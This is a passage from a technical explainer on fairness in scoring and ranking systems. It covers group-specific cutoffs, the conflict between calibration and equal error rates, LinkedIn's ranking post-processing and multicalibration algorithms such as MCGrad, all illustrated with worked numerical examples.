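DiCiccio and colleagues first test whether the groups' marginal outcomes differ at the current cutoff. If they do, the engineers estimate each group's outcome curve and look for cutoffs that satisfy

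f̂_A(t_A) = f̂_B(t_B).

Many pairs of cutoffs do. Engineers can raise the cutoff of the group that has the easier standard, lower the other group's, or do some of both. To settle on one pair, they can require that the platform select as many people as before:

p_A · P(S ≥ t_A | A) + p_B · P(S ≥ t_B | B) = P(S ≥ t).

Here p_g is group g's share of the candidates and t is the old common cutoff. DiCiccio and colleagues describe this constraint in words, but their printed formula also includes outcome rates and would hold a different quantity fixed. They prove that a solution exists when the outcome curves and score distributions are continuous.

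In this example, groups A and B each have 8,000 candidates, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. A's scores are correct, and B's are 0.1 too low throughout.

| Rule | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | A selected | B selected | Marginal outcome | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4,000 | 4,000 | A 0.40, B 0.50 | 5,200 |
| Raise A's | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 4,750 |
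| Lower B's | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.40 | 5,650 |
| Keep the total | 0.45 | 0.35 | 3,500 | 4,500 | 0.45 | 5,225 |

All three corrections equalise the marginal outcomes, but they differ in who gains and loses places. Raising A's cutoff takes 1,000 places from A and gives none to B. Lowering B's cutoff adds 1,000 places for B, which is possible for notifications but not for a list with a fixed number of slots. Changing both cutoffs while keeping the total number of places fixed moves 500 places from A to B. This produces only 25 more successes, because the people who gain places are only slightly more likely to succeed than those who lose them. The correction therefore matters much more to the 500 people who gain a place and the 500 who lose one than to the platform.

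If the platform knows what a success is worth and what a failure costs, it can derive c instead of fixing the total. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) gives the example of a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. Lending to someone whose chance of repaying is p is worthwhile when 7p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.3. Each group's cutoff should then be the score at which its members have a 30% chance of repaying.

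### Missing outcomes below the cutoff

When Roth and colleagues studied InstaJobs, they had outcomes only for members who had received a notification. With data like these, raising a cutoff is easier than lowering it, because the platform already has outcomes for people above the current cutoff. Lowering it requires guessing the outcomes of people the platform has always rejected.

DiCiccio and colleagues suggest fitting a straight line to the outcomes just above the cutoff and extending it downwards. In the example, B's line would pass through 0.55 at a score of 0.45 and 0.50 at 0.40, giving a rate of 0.40 at a score of 0.30. But the true curve might bend, and if the actual rate at that score were 0.30, a platform that moved B's cutoff there would admit people with poorer prospects than the A members it rejects.

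The platform can instead move the cutoff in small steps and test again after each, or lower it temporarily to collect the missing outcomes. A trial leads to some failures, but it gives the platform data to use in place of a guess. Including only a random fraction of the candidates below the cutoff limits the number of failures.

A platform shouldn't choose which cutoff to move based on convenience. If it is satisfied with the standard it applies to A, raising A's cutoff disadvantages A's members because of an error in B's scores. InstaJobs under-predicted for men, and the easy correction would have been to send women fewer notifications. A trial with a lower cutoff for men could instead have shown whether sending men more notifications was worthwhile.

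### Equal precision is a different target

Cutoffs can serve other aims, such as equal error rates, which usually require different values. Another aim is equal precision among those selected, the narrower sense of "predictive parity", which is easily confused with equal marginal outcomes. Benger and Ligett point out that a single cutoff generally produces unequal precision, even when scores are perfectly calibrated for each group.

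In the example with 16,000 candidates, the correction that keeps the total at 8,000 gives a precision of 0.625 in A and 0.675 in B, even though the platform now holds both groups to the same standard. To equalise precision with the same total, the platform would have to move the cutoffs further apart, to 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B. Precision would then be 0.65 in both groups, but the marginal outcome would be 0.50 in A and 0.40 in B, so the platform would reject A members with a 49% chance of success and accept B members with a 41% chance. Expected successes would fall back to 5,200, the number before any correction.

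Baumann and colleagues show that equal precision can lead to much stranger decisions. Suppose their bank must reach the same precision q in both groups. If it makes n loans, it expects to earn

n × (7q − 3(1 − q)).

For any given q above 0.3, profit depends only on the number of loans, so the bank wants to make as many as it can. In a group whose overall repayment rate is below q, it starts with the best applicants and works down until the average repayment rate among its borrowers falls to q. In a group whose overall rate is above q, lending to everyone would put the average above q, so the bank must reject some applicants. Rejecting the best ones lowers the average to q with the fewest rejections, so the most profitable rule for that group is to lend only to people *below* a certain score.

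This happened in one of their simulations. In both cases below, the stronger group's overall repayment rate is 60% and the weaker group's is 39%. Only the groups' relative sizes differ.

| Relative size | Group | Precision with one cutoff of 0.30 | Who gets a loan under equal precision | Precision then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Weaker | 0.51 | 0.44 and above | 0.60 |
| Equal | Stronger | 0.63 | 0.08 and above | 0.60 |
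| Stronger group a tenth the size | Weaker | 0.51 | 0.37 and above | 0.56 |
| Stronger group a tenth the size | Stronger | 0.63 | 0.84 and below | 0.56 |

When the stronger group is small, the bank refuses its members who are most likely to repay and lends to those who almost certainly won't. It does this because keeping the small group's precision high would force it to reject too many profitable applicants from the large group. When the groups are the same size, the bank no longer refuses the stronger group's most likely repayers, but the result is still hardly fair. The bank lends to a member of the stronger group with a 10% chance of repaying but refuses a member of the weaker group with a 40% chance.

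Baumann and colleagues also applied the constraint to data from COMPAS, a tool American judges use to predict reoffending. When they counted releasing a future reoffender as ten times as bad as a needless detention, the best single cutoff was a risk of 0.15, above which everyone would be detained. Requiring equal precision changed the cutoff to 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for everyone else, which would mean detaining nearly all non-white defendants.

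Upper limits are unlikely when places are scarce. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, prove that ordinary cutoffs are optimal if, under the best single cutoff, each group's precision is at least as high as the highest overall success rate of any group. This condition isn't necessary. The equal-sized groups above fail it, since 0.51 is less than 0.60, but ordinary cutoffs are still best for them. Zeng and colleagues expect the condition to hold in recruitment and admissions, where applicants far outnumber places, and recommend a different fairness measure where it fails. Most recommenders probably meet it too. But the example with 16,000 candidates also meets it, and requiring equal precision there still lost the whole gain from the correction.

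Some definitions of fairness also require equal outcome rates among the rejected. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule must then treat people inconsistently within every group but one. The rule that Benger and Ligett derive does so partly by lottery. Suppose a group has an overall success rate of 0.4, and a cutoff selects members with a precision of 0.7. If the platform instead decides half the group's cases by a lottery that selects the same share of people, precision falls to 0.55. This can match the precision of a weaker group, but some of the stronger group's best candidates lose their places by chance.

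A platform could forbid upper limits and lotteries, which few would want to defend in public. That would remove the most absurd results, but people near the cutoffs would still face different standards depending on their group. Changing the technique wouldn't help much either. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that for a broad class of fairness measures, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's goals are always group-specific cutoffs, sometimes with upper limits. This holds whether engineers change the data, the training or the output. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained for fairness applied different cutoffs to two groups without access to group membership.

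The problem therefore lies in the target, equal precision across groups. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2023), in *Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, object that it achieves fairness between groups at the expense of people within a group who have a stronger claim to be selected. For repairing under-prediction, it has a more basic defect, because scores that are already right can fail it. Whether precision is equal also depends heavily on the cutoff. In the COMPAS data, the same model had a precision of 0.92 for both groups at a cutoff of 0.85, but 0.42 and 0.50 at a cutoff of 0.15.

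### Cutoffs or recalibration

Setting separate cutoffs takes less information about the score than recalibration does. In the example that keeps the total fixed, engineers need accurate outcome curves only between scores of 0.35 and 0.45, whereas for a full recalibration map they need data across the whole range. This helps with a small group, provided enough of its members score near the cutoff. But if the platform later selects many more or many fewer people, the engineers have to estimate a different part of the curve.

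Both methods require knowing each candidate's group when the decision is made. A company without that information might adjust one shared cutoff, but this can't put a B member ahead of an A member with a higher raw score. In the school early-warning system that *Fairness Theatre* examined, tuning a shared cutoff for fairness moved it from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46 and achieved little.

Cutoffs are also easier to reverse than recalibration. They leave the stored scores unchanged, so an engineer can restore the old rule by editing one number per group. Recalibrated scores may already have been used in other models and reports, where their effects are harder to trace. Separate cutoffs are simple to publish and check, but they look like a double standard, and the platform has to explain why they are not. With recalibration, the platform can state a single standard for everyone, but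 outsiders need to see the recalibration maps to know how group membership affects the scores.

For ranked lists, recalibration is usually the better choice. Korevaar and colleagues note that a ranker has no fixed threshold, because each item competes with the others in its list. With ten slots, the effective cutoff is the tenth-highest score, which might be 0.40 in one list and 0.70 in the next. Engineers would need to know group B's equivalent of every possible cutoff, which amounts to estimating the whole recalibration map. Even with the right cutoff for each list, they would still have to rank the ten selected members.

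A simpler substitute is to add a fixed bonus to every B member's score, which is exactly right if B's scores are all too low by the same amount. If they are 0.1 too low at 0.4 but accurate at 0.7, a bonus of 0.1 would push B's strongest candidates above A members with better prospects.

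## Why calibrated scores and equal error rates conflict

After a platform corrects its scores for under-prediction, it may select a far smaller share of the promising candidates in one group than in another. Many researchers judge fairness by whether these shares are equal. Calibrated scores rarely produce equal shares unless the groups have the same overall outcome rate or the model makes no mistakes, so correcting under-prediction may create a difference in the shares.

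### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Write D = 1 if the platform selects a candidate and D = 0 if it does not. Two rates then describe how the platform treats each group g:

TPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)
FPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share selected among candidates who would have the outcome. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share selected among those who would not. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines **equal opportunity** as the same TPR in every group, and **equalized odds** as the same TPR and the same FPR in every group.

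In the running example, 300 of A's 1,000 members and 400 of B's would accept an invitation. The table shows what happens when the platform has 500 slots.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | TPR in A | TPR in B | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 250 | 250 | 33% | 31% | 225 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0 | 500 | 0% | 62.5% | 250 |
| Equal opportunity | 242 | 258 | 32% | 32% | 226 |

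Although the raw scores were 0.1 too low for every member of B, they came close to equal opportunity. Recalibration removes the error but creates a gap of 62.5 percentage points between the groups' true positive rates, and none of the 300 members of A who would accept gets a place.

In the last row, the platform selects *a* members from A's upper score level and *b* from B's, where *a* + *b* = 500 and 0.4*a*/300 = 0.5*b*/400. This rule depends only on the order of scores within each group, so it selects the same number of members from each group whether the scores are raw or recalibrated. It gives up 24 of the 25 acceptances that recalibration added.

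The gap would usually be smaller on a finer scale of scores, but the conflict doesn't depend on the number of slots. Under the raw scores, members who would accept average 0.333 in A and 0.325 in B. After recalibration, they average 0.333 and 0.425. B's members accept more often, which the raw scores didn't show because they under-predicted for B.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Take a group of N candidates and let p be its base rate, the share who would have the outcome. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the precision, the share of selected candidates who have the outcome. The platform selects p·N·TPR candidates with the outcome and (1 − p)·N·FPR without it. By the definition of precision, the second number divided by the first is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

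FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal TPRs, the FPR for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants, since 0.51/0.49 is 1.6 times 0.39/0.61. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cutoff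 for "high risk" that ProPublica's critics preferred.

Chouldechova uses "predictive parity" in the narrower sense of equal precision above a cutoff. Calibrated scores need not have equal precision, so the identity alone does not rule out calibration together with equalized odds. For example, suppose that scores are calibrated in both groups. In A, 29% of members score 0.52 and the rest score 0.21, while in B, 32% score 0.625 and the rest score 0.29. The base rates are about 30% and 40%, but a single cutoff of 0.4 gives both groups a TPR of about 50% and an FPR of about 20%.

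This works only at one well-placed cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that it cannot extend to the scores as a whole. They ask for three things: calibration within each group, the same average score in every group among people with the outcome, and the same average among people without it. Call these two averages y and x. In a calibrated group the overall average score equals the base rate, so

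p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

When scores are calibrated within two groups that have different base rates, the groups can share the same average score for people without the outcome (x) and for people with it (y) only if prediction is perfect, meaning x = 0 and y = 1. Equal base rates are the other exception. They make calibration and both equal averages possible, for instance by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but don't guarantee them. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. It also matters for ranked lists, where the effective cutoff changes from list to list. Equalized odds at every cutoff would make both averages equal across groups, which is impossible for calibrated scores outside these two exceptions.

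The conflict shrinks as the model's predictions improve. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.4, suppose people with the outcome have an average score of 0.5 in both groups. People without it must then average 0.21 in one group and 0.33 in the other. If people with the outcome average 0.9, those averages fall to 0.04 and 0.07, a negligible difference. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that practitioners who tolerate small violations can often do well on several measures at once without losing accuracy. That is compatible with the theorem when predictions are good or base rates are close. In the running example, nobody's corrected score is above 0.5, so there is little room to do well on several measures at once.

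### What can be combined with calibration

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a score can sometimes stay calibrated while satisfying half of equalized odds, though this has a drawback. The paper measures errors by average scores, so the error rate for people with the outcome is one minus their average score. A calibrated score can equalise one such error rate across groups, or one weighted combination of the rates for people with and without the outcome. It can't equalise two different combinations unless prediction is perfect or the base rates match.

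If nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the only option is to make the other group's predictions worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing a random fraction α of the better-served group and replacing their scores with the group's base rate:

α = (g₁ − g₂) / (g₂ᵇᵃˢᵉ − g₂)

Here g₁ is the cost in the worse-served group, g₂ is the cost in the better-served group, and g₂ᵇᵃˢᵉ is what the cost in the better-served group would be if everyone in it received the group's base rate as their score. The scores remain calibrated because people chosen at random from that group have the outcome at its base rate.

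Even this fails in the running example. After recalibration, would-be accepters have an average score of 0.425 in B and 0.333 in A. Giving every B member the group's base rate of 0.4 would still leave B's average above A's. If better features raised A's average to 0.41, the two averages could be made equal, but the platform would have to replace the scores of a randomly chosen 60% of B's members with the base rate.

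Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. For income predictions, they equalised the error rate among high earners between men and women, but the gap among low earners grew. For heart disease, the chosen error measure was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older patients, so the method changed little. For COMPAS, the method had no solution. They conclude that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to try to combine them.

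*Maximal Fairness* (2023) considers seven common fairness measures and finds twelve combinations that can be satisfied at the same time, but not if another of the seven is added. None of these combinations contains more than three measures.

### Cutoffs that equalise error rates

A platform that chooses equal error rates can reach them by post-processing. Hardt and colleagues plot each group's TPR against its FPR as the cutoff moves, which gives the group's ROC curve. For equal opportunity, the platform picks the TPR with the lowest expected loss from wrong decisions, then sets each group's cutoff to produce that TPR. If scores are continuous, one fixed cutoff per group is enough.

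Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point on the plot, and their curves may not cross at a useful point. Choosing randomly between cutoffs can move a group to a point below its own curve but never above it. The best common point therefore lies on whichever curve is lower, and the platform has to make worse decisions than it could for the group it predicts better.

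In the running example with 500 slots, that group is A. Equalized odds gives A about 245 slots. Of these, 11 go to members with a 20% chance of accepting, while more than half of A's members with a 40% chance get no slot. Expected acceptances fall to about 223, slightly fewer than with the uncorrected scores.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because if the worst-predicted group limits overall performance, the decision-maker has a reason to collect better data about that group. That incentive is real, but until someone acts on it, people lose places because of the poor data. Group-specific cutoffs also tend to treat similar people differently when they belong to different groups, as Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) note in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*.

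### LinkedIn's methods for rankings

A single cutoff does not suit a ranked list. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) extends both criteria to rankings by requiring them at every possible cutoff. Candidates with the outcome must then have the same distribution of scores in each group.

One method for achieving equal opportunity replaces each score s with F_g(s), the share of group g's successful candidates (those who would accept) who scored s or less. A member of B who scores higher than 70% of B's successful candidates gets 0.7, as does a member of A who scores higher than 70% of A's. The new score is a percentile, so it no longer estimates anyone's chance of success. Stretching the percentiles back to the original range of scores helps other systems that expect that range, but it does not restore calibration within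 groups.

For equalized odds, the method divides the score range into intervals and moves candidates between them at random. A candidate in group g moves from interval k to interval k′ with probability p(k, k′, g). An optimisation program sets these probabilities so that, after the moves, each interval holds the same share of every group's successful candidates and the same share of every group's unsuccessful ones. Many sets of probabilities meet these conditions, so the program selects the one that changes scores least on average or preserves the most ranking accuracy.

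Recorded responses understate the quality of candidates who appeared far down the list, so Nandy and colleagues estimate a decay factor for each position j:

wⱼ = P(response at position j | response at position 1).

If a candidate who would get a response at the top has only half the chance at position 3, each response recorded there counts as two. For equalized odds, the method also subtracts the added successes from the number of failures at that position. The method assumes that responses decay at the same rate for every candidate and every list, and that someone ignored at the top would also be ignored lower down. If B's members tend to appear in lists that viewers rarely scroll through, the adjustment will be too weak for them.

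Finally, a blending parameter α between 0 and 1 controls how far to go:

new score = α × (transformed score) + (1 − α) × (original score).

Nandy and colleagues simulated 50,000 items in two groups, with true response rates of 40% and 50%, and filled lists of 50 slots. The transformations made the groups' score distributions match as intended. As α rose, the equal-opportunity version also increased the share of items that got a response. They present this as a counterexample to the belief that fairness always reduces performance.

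The original scores in this simulation were very poor, however. Items in the stronger group got a large bonus largely unrelated to their quality. The stronger group's unsuccessful items had an average relevance of 2.0, while the weaker group's successful items averaged 1.6. The ranker therefore badly under-predicted for the weaker group, and recalibration would have helped too. The simulation doesn't show that equal opportunity involves no trade-off when scores are already calibrated.

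The researchers also ran a live test on a system that recommends people to connect with. The groups were frequent and infrequent users of the service, and a recommendation counted as a success if the viewer sent an invitation. They fitted the methods on two weeks of data, changed only the top 100 candidates in each list and set α to 0.99.

| Change for infrequent members | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
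|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | +5.72% | +2.77% |
| Invitations accepted | +4.85% | +2.26% |

Neither method had a statistically significant effect on frequent members. Acceptances grew a little more slowly than invitations, so infrequent members were somewhat less likely to accept the extra invitations than the earlier ones. The overall gain is still encouraging and suggests that the old ranking had placed infrequent members too low. If so, recalibration might have produced much of the same benefit, but the test did not compare the two.

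### Six corrections of a student-risk score

*Fairness Theatre*, the test of an early warning system for students, shows how error rates can shift when an organisation applies published corrections to a calibrated score. The researchers used records from an Ontario college and built a stand-in for its commercial system. The model predicts whether a student will complete the programme, and advisers contact those predicted not to. A false positive here is a struggling student who is predicted to complete the programme, so no adviser contacts them.

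The researchers first calibrated the scores separately for domestic and international students, then applied each correction. Three of these steps gave the following results by residency.

| Step | TPR, domestic | TPR, international | FPR, domestic | FPR, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5% | 93.7% | 37.4% | 41.3% |
| After calibration | 92.1% | 98.1% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Plus reject option | 88.3% | 98.3% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
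| Plus bias mitigation | 92.1% | 99.0% | 43.8% | 77.3% |

Calibration alone more than tripled the FPR gap, from 3.9 to 12.5 percentage points, though *Fairness Theatre* calls the widening slight. The rates imply that about 66% of domestic students and 84% of international students complete their programmes, so some conflict was unavoidable. Calibration also led the model to predict success for more students in both groups, which accounts for part of the change.

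Two corrections, reject option and bias mitigation, then made the gap worse. Reject option reverses predictions close to the cutoff to favour the group treated as disadvantaged over everyone else. Bias mitigation uses a second model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to another group. The researchers had programmed both to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged, which here meant international students. But the model already predicted success for 92% of international students, compared with 76% of domestic students. All 706 predictions that bias mitigation changed were for international students.

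When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower rate of predicted success, the reject option method cut the gap in that rate from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points. It also raised the false positive rate for domestic students to 49.9%, so advisers would have missed more of the domestic students who were struggling. Bias mitigation changed nothing under the new rule.

A third method, called modification with bias scores, nearly equalised the true positive rates of women and men by predicting success for almost everyone. It identified over 99% of the successful students of each gender but missed 84% of the struggling women and 73% of the struggling men. Another method set a separate cutoff for each group so that it predicted success for about half of every group, which would have given advisers too many students to contact. Fitting a separate logistic curve for each group changed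 at most 23 of the 42,138 predictions for any attribute, and a single shared cutoff achieved little.

The misdirected corrections resulted from the researchers' rule about group size, and none of the six methods was the equal-opportunity cutoff of Hardt and colleagues. The study is therefore weak evidence against equal opportunity as a goal, but much better evidence that an organisation should check both error rates, and which group gains, before trusting a correction.

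### Partial compromises

A platform can also choose a point between the two targets. In the running example, moving ten places from A to B adds one acceptance and widens the gap between the groups' TPRs by about 2.6 percentage points. If the platform allows a gap of ten points, it can expect about 230 acceptances, compared with 226 under strict equal opportunity and 250 under recalibration.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) automate this kind of search in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. Like the LinkedIn method for equalized odds, their program moves candidates between score intervals with probabilities that depend on their group. It looks for the smallest change that keeps three differences between groups within chosen limits: the difference in score distributions among all candidates (demographic parity), the difference in score distributions among candidates with the same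 outcome (equalized odds), and the difference in outcome rates at equal scores (predictive parity).

In a comparison with the method of Pleiss and colleagues, the program reduced the largest equalized-odds gap on new data from 0.033 to 0.014 with almost no loss of ranking accuracy. The gap in outcome rates at equal scores went from 0.146 to 0.155, a change within the margin of error, while their method raised it to 0.415. In a second comparison, the program lowered the outcome-rate gap from 0.109 to 0.099, also within the margin of error. So the program made error rates more equal without clearly worsening predictive parity, but it did not reliably improve both. Its equalized-odds gap is also measured one interval at a time, and small gaps in neighbouring intervals can add up to a larger difference at a cutoff.

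The right compromise may change after launch, for instance when a regulator tightens its rules. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) train a model whose trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be adjusted without retraining. An operator sets the largest acceptable difference between the groups' selection rates, and a quick search finds the group-specific cutoffs that meet it. Training also changes the model's internal features so that later adjustments reduce accuracy less. The method outperformed ordinary post-processing on real datasets and was competitive with methods that need retraining for every new setting.

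But equal selection rates are a different goal from equal error rates. In the running example, they would give each group 250 places, as the uncorrected scores did. An operator who set this control to its maximum would therefore undo the correction to B's scores.

### Which target should a platform choose?

The case for calibration is that it holds everyone to one standard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern decisions at the margin, and whether a decision-maker applies the same threshold to everyone. Error rates, like average outcomes, also depend on people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even under a single threshold. This problem is called infra-marginality. LinkedIn's rule that equally qualified candidates should get similar scores reflects a similar view. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues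 say this choice is consistent with Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard but acknowledge that the industry has no consensus.

The weakness of this argument is that it counts people as "equally qualified" when they look equally promising on the available features. A model with no information about A's individual members could give each of them A's base rate of 0.3 and still be perfectly calibrated. A's best members would then rank below every B member who scored above 0.3, even though the scores were right on average for A. Calibration alone gives the platform no reason to learn more about A's members.

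Defenders of equal error rates start with the people who would have succeeded. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants to see an advertisement for football, an interest more common among men. Under their condition, women who want to see the ad should get the same score on average as men who do. The argument is stronger when a mistake leads to punishment. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating lengthens a sentence, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants who would not reoffend is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the rating adds two years and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, defendants in one group who would not reoffend serve almost five months more on average than those in the other.

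The reply is that the platform can't see who would succeed, so it can help A's would-be accepters only by selecting A members on weaker evidence. In the running example, equal opportunity gives places to 97 would-be accepters from A but takes places from 121 in B. B's members can fairly object that they lost those places to people with poorer prospects.

Hardt and colleagues also concede that their criterion can't be used to determine which kind of score needs correcting. They construct two cases. In one, the most accurate score adds points for group membership itself, and the equalized-odds version removes them. In the other, the most accurate score is a person's wealth, which determines whether they repay a loan, and the equalized-odds version has to adjust it by group. The correction seems to remove a prejudice in the first case but add a handicap in the second. Yet the statistics for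 groups, outcomes and both scores are identical in the two cases, so no test based on those data can distinguish them.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) proposes moving the debate from formal definitions to what it calls substantive fairness. That is reasonable for courts and public services, but a platform that already knows its scores are too low for one group has a narrower problem, which calibration addresses directly. Equal opportunity would restore fewer than half of B's lost places in the example, and it could require a change even when every score was right. Equalized odds is even less appealing for a list of suggested contacts, because appearing there does little harm to a member who would decline an invitation.

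A large difference in TPRs after recalibration is still worth investigating, because it may mean that the model has too little information about one group. Pleiss and colleagues recommend getting better data or features for the worse-served group rather than adjusting its scores. Suppose a new feature splits A's 500 members at 0.4 into 250 with a true chance of 0.6 and 250 with 0.2. With 500 slots, the platform would select the 250 strongest from A and 250 from B. Expected acceptances would rise from 250 to 275. The TPRs would be 50% in A and 31% in B, and the gap between them would be less than a third as wide as before.

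## Calibrating over many overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated for women and for newcomers but far too low for women who are newcomers. In the table, 1,500 members of a professional network all have a score of 0.4 for accepting an invitation.

| Group | Members | Acceptances the score implies | True acceptances | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, newcomers | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
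| Women, established | 400 | 160 | 140 | 0.35 |
| Men, newcomers | 200 | 80 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Men, established | 800 | 320 | 340 | 0.425 |
| All women | 500 | 200 | 200 | 0.40 |
| All newcomers | 300 | 120 | 120 | 0.40 |

Men as a whole and established members as a whole also accept 40% of invitations. Recalibrating by gender, by length of membership, or by one after the other would therefore change nothing. Newcomer women would keep a score of 0.4 although they accept 60% of invitations, because lower rates among other women and other newcomers offset the error in each group's average.

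A platform could treat every combination of attributes as a separate group. That is easy with four combinations, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Most of those groups would contain too few people to measure.

### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a condition for this situation, **multicalibration**. The platform chooses a family of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. The score is multicalibrated if, for every group g in the family and every score s,

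|P(Y = 1 | S = s, member of g) − s| ≤ α.

The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group's members, since nobody can measure the outcome rate at a score that hardly anyone has.

How strict multicalibration is depends on the family of groups it covers. If the family contains only women and men, multicalibration is ordinary group calibration with a tolerance. If it contains every possible set of people, one of those sets is everyone who would accept but has a low score, so only perfect predictions could satisfy it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a family between these extremes, made up of all sufficiently large groups that a simple rule can pick out from the available data. The rule might be a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, and it need not involve gender or any other sensitive attribute.

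Multicalibration partly answers the objection that a platform can satisfy calibration by scoring everyone in a group at the group's base rate. Suppose half of a group's members are certain to accept and the other half are certain to decline. A score of 0.5 for all of them is calibrated for the group. But if a simple rule separates the halves, each half is also a group in the family, and the score is wrong by 0.5 for both. Multicalibration therefore requires the platform to use the information it holds, but not to collect more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that the guarantee may mean little when the data about a group are poor.

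### The original algorithm

Their algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, though it can also start from an existing model's scores. It divides the score range into narrow intervals and then proceeds as follows.

1. Take one group and one interval, and find the group's members whose current scores lie in that interval. Skip them if they are a tiny part of the group.
2. Compare their average score with their outcome rate.
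3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of each of these members.
4. Move on to the next combination of group and interval, and keep going round until a full pass changes nothing.

At the end, everyone in the same interval gets that interval's average score.

Suppose the family in the example consists of women, men, newcomers, established members, and women who are newcomers. The tolerance is 0.02 and the intervals are 0.05 wide. The first pass finds an error only in the last group and raises its scores from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes the other errors detectable. The women still at 0.4 are all established members with a rate of 0.35, so the second pass lowers their scores to 0.35. The newcomers still at 0.4 are all men, and their scores fall to 0.3. Only established men are left at 0.4, and their scores rise to 0.425. All four combinations now have the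 right score, although the family included only one of them.

The process has to stop because every correction brings the scores closer to the true rates. If n people have scores that are too low by δ on average, adding δ reduces the sum of squared errors by nδ². The four corrections above reduce it by 4, 1, 2 and 0.5. Each correction must reduce the sum by at least a certain amount, and the sum can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

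The correction therefore need not reduce accuracy, just as with recalibrating each group separately. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final squared error exceeds the original model's by less than 6α. That bound is loose, since a tolerance of α = 0.02 would allow an increase of up to 0.12, so the argument about nδ² is a better reason to expect that accuracy won't fall.

The argument assumes that the algorithm has the true outcome rates. In practice it estimates them, and it chooses what to check next based on earlier results from the same data, which makes it easy to fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by restricting the algorithm's access to the data. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a set of people and gets back either confirmation that it is close enough to the outcome rate or a slightly noisy estimate of that rate.

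To score a new member, the platform must replay the saved corrections in order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode leaves out this step. The order matters. A new woman who starts at 0.4 first rises to 0.6, so the later rule that lowers women at 0.4 no longer applies to her. If the platform applied that rule first, she would end at 0.35.

Checking every group on every pass also becomes slow as the number of groups grows. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can do the searching instead, if it can find groups whose membership correlates with the score's errors.

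### How MCGrad replaces the list of groups

Meta's engineers use boosted decision trees for that search. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCGRAD* that many engineers at the company struggled to say which groups needed protection. Their method, MCGrad, therefore needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for the groups itself.

Boosting builds a model from many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. MCGrad first converts the existing score f₀ into log-odds F₀. In round t, it fits a boosted model hₜ whose inputs are the features and the current score fₜ₋₁. Because trees can split on both the features and the score, a leaf can combine a group with a score interval, such as "women who joined this year and score between 0.35 and 0.45". Such leaves are like the sets that the original algorithm checks one by one.

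MCGrad then adds the correction and rescales the result:

Fₜ = θₜ · (Fₜ₋₁ + hₜ)

The multiplier θₜ is the single number that minimizes log-loss. Boosting takes small steps to avoid overfitting, so its correction tends to be slightly too small. A multiplier just above 1 makes up the difference without the many extra trees that boosting might otherwise need.

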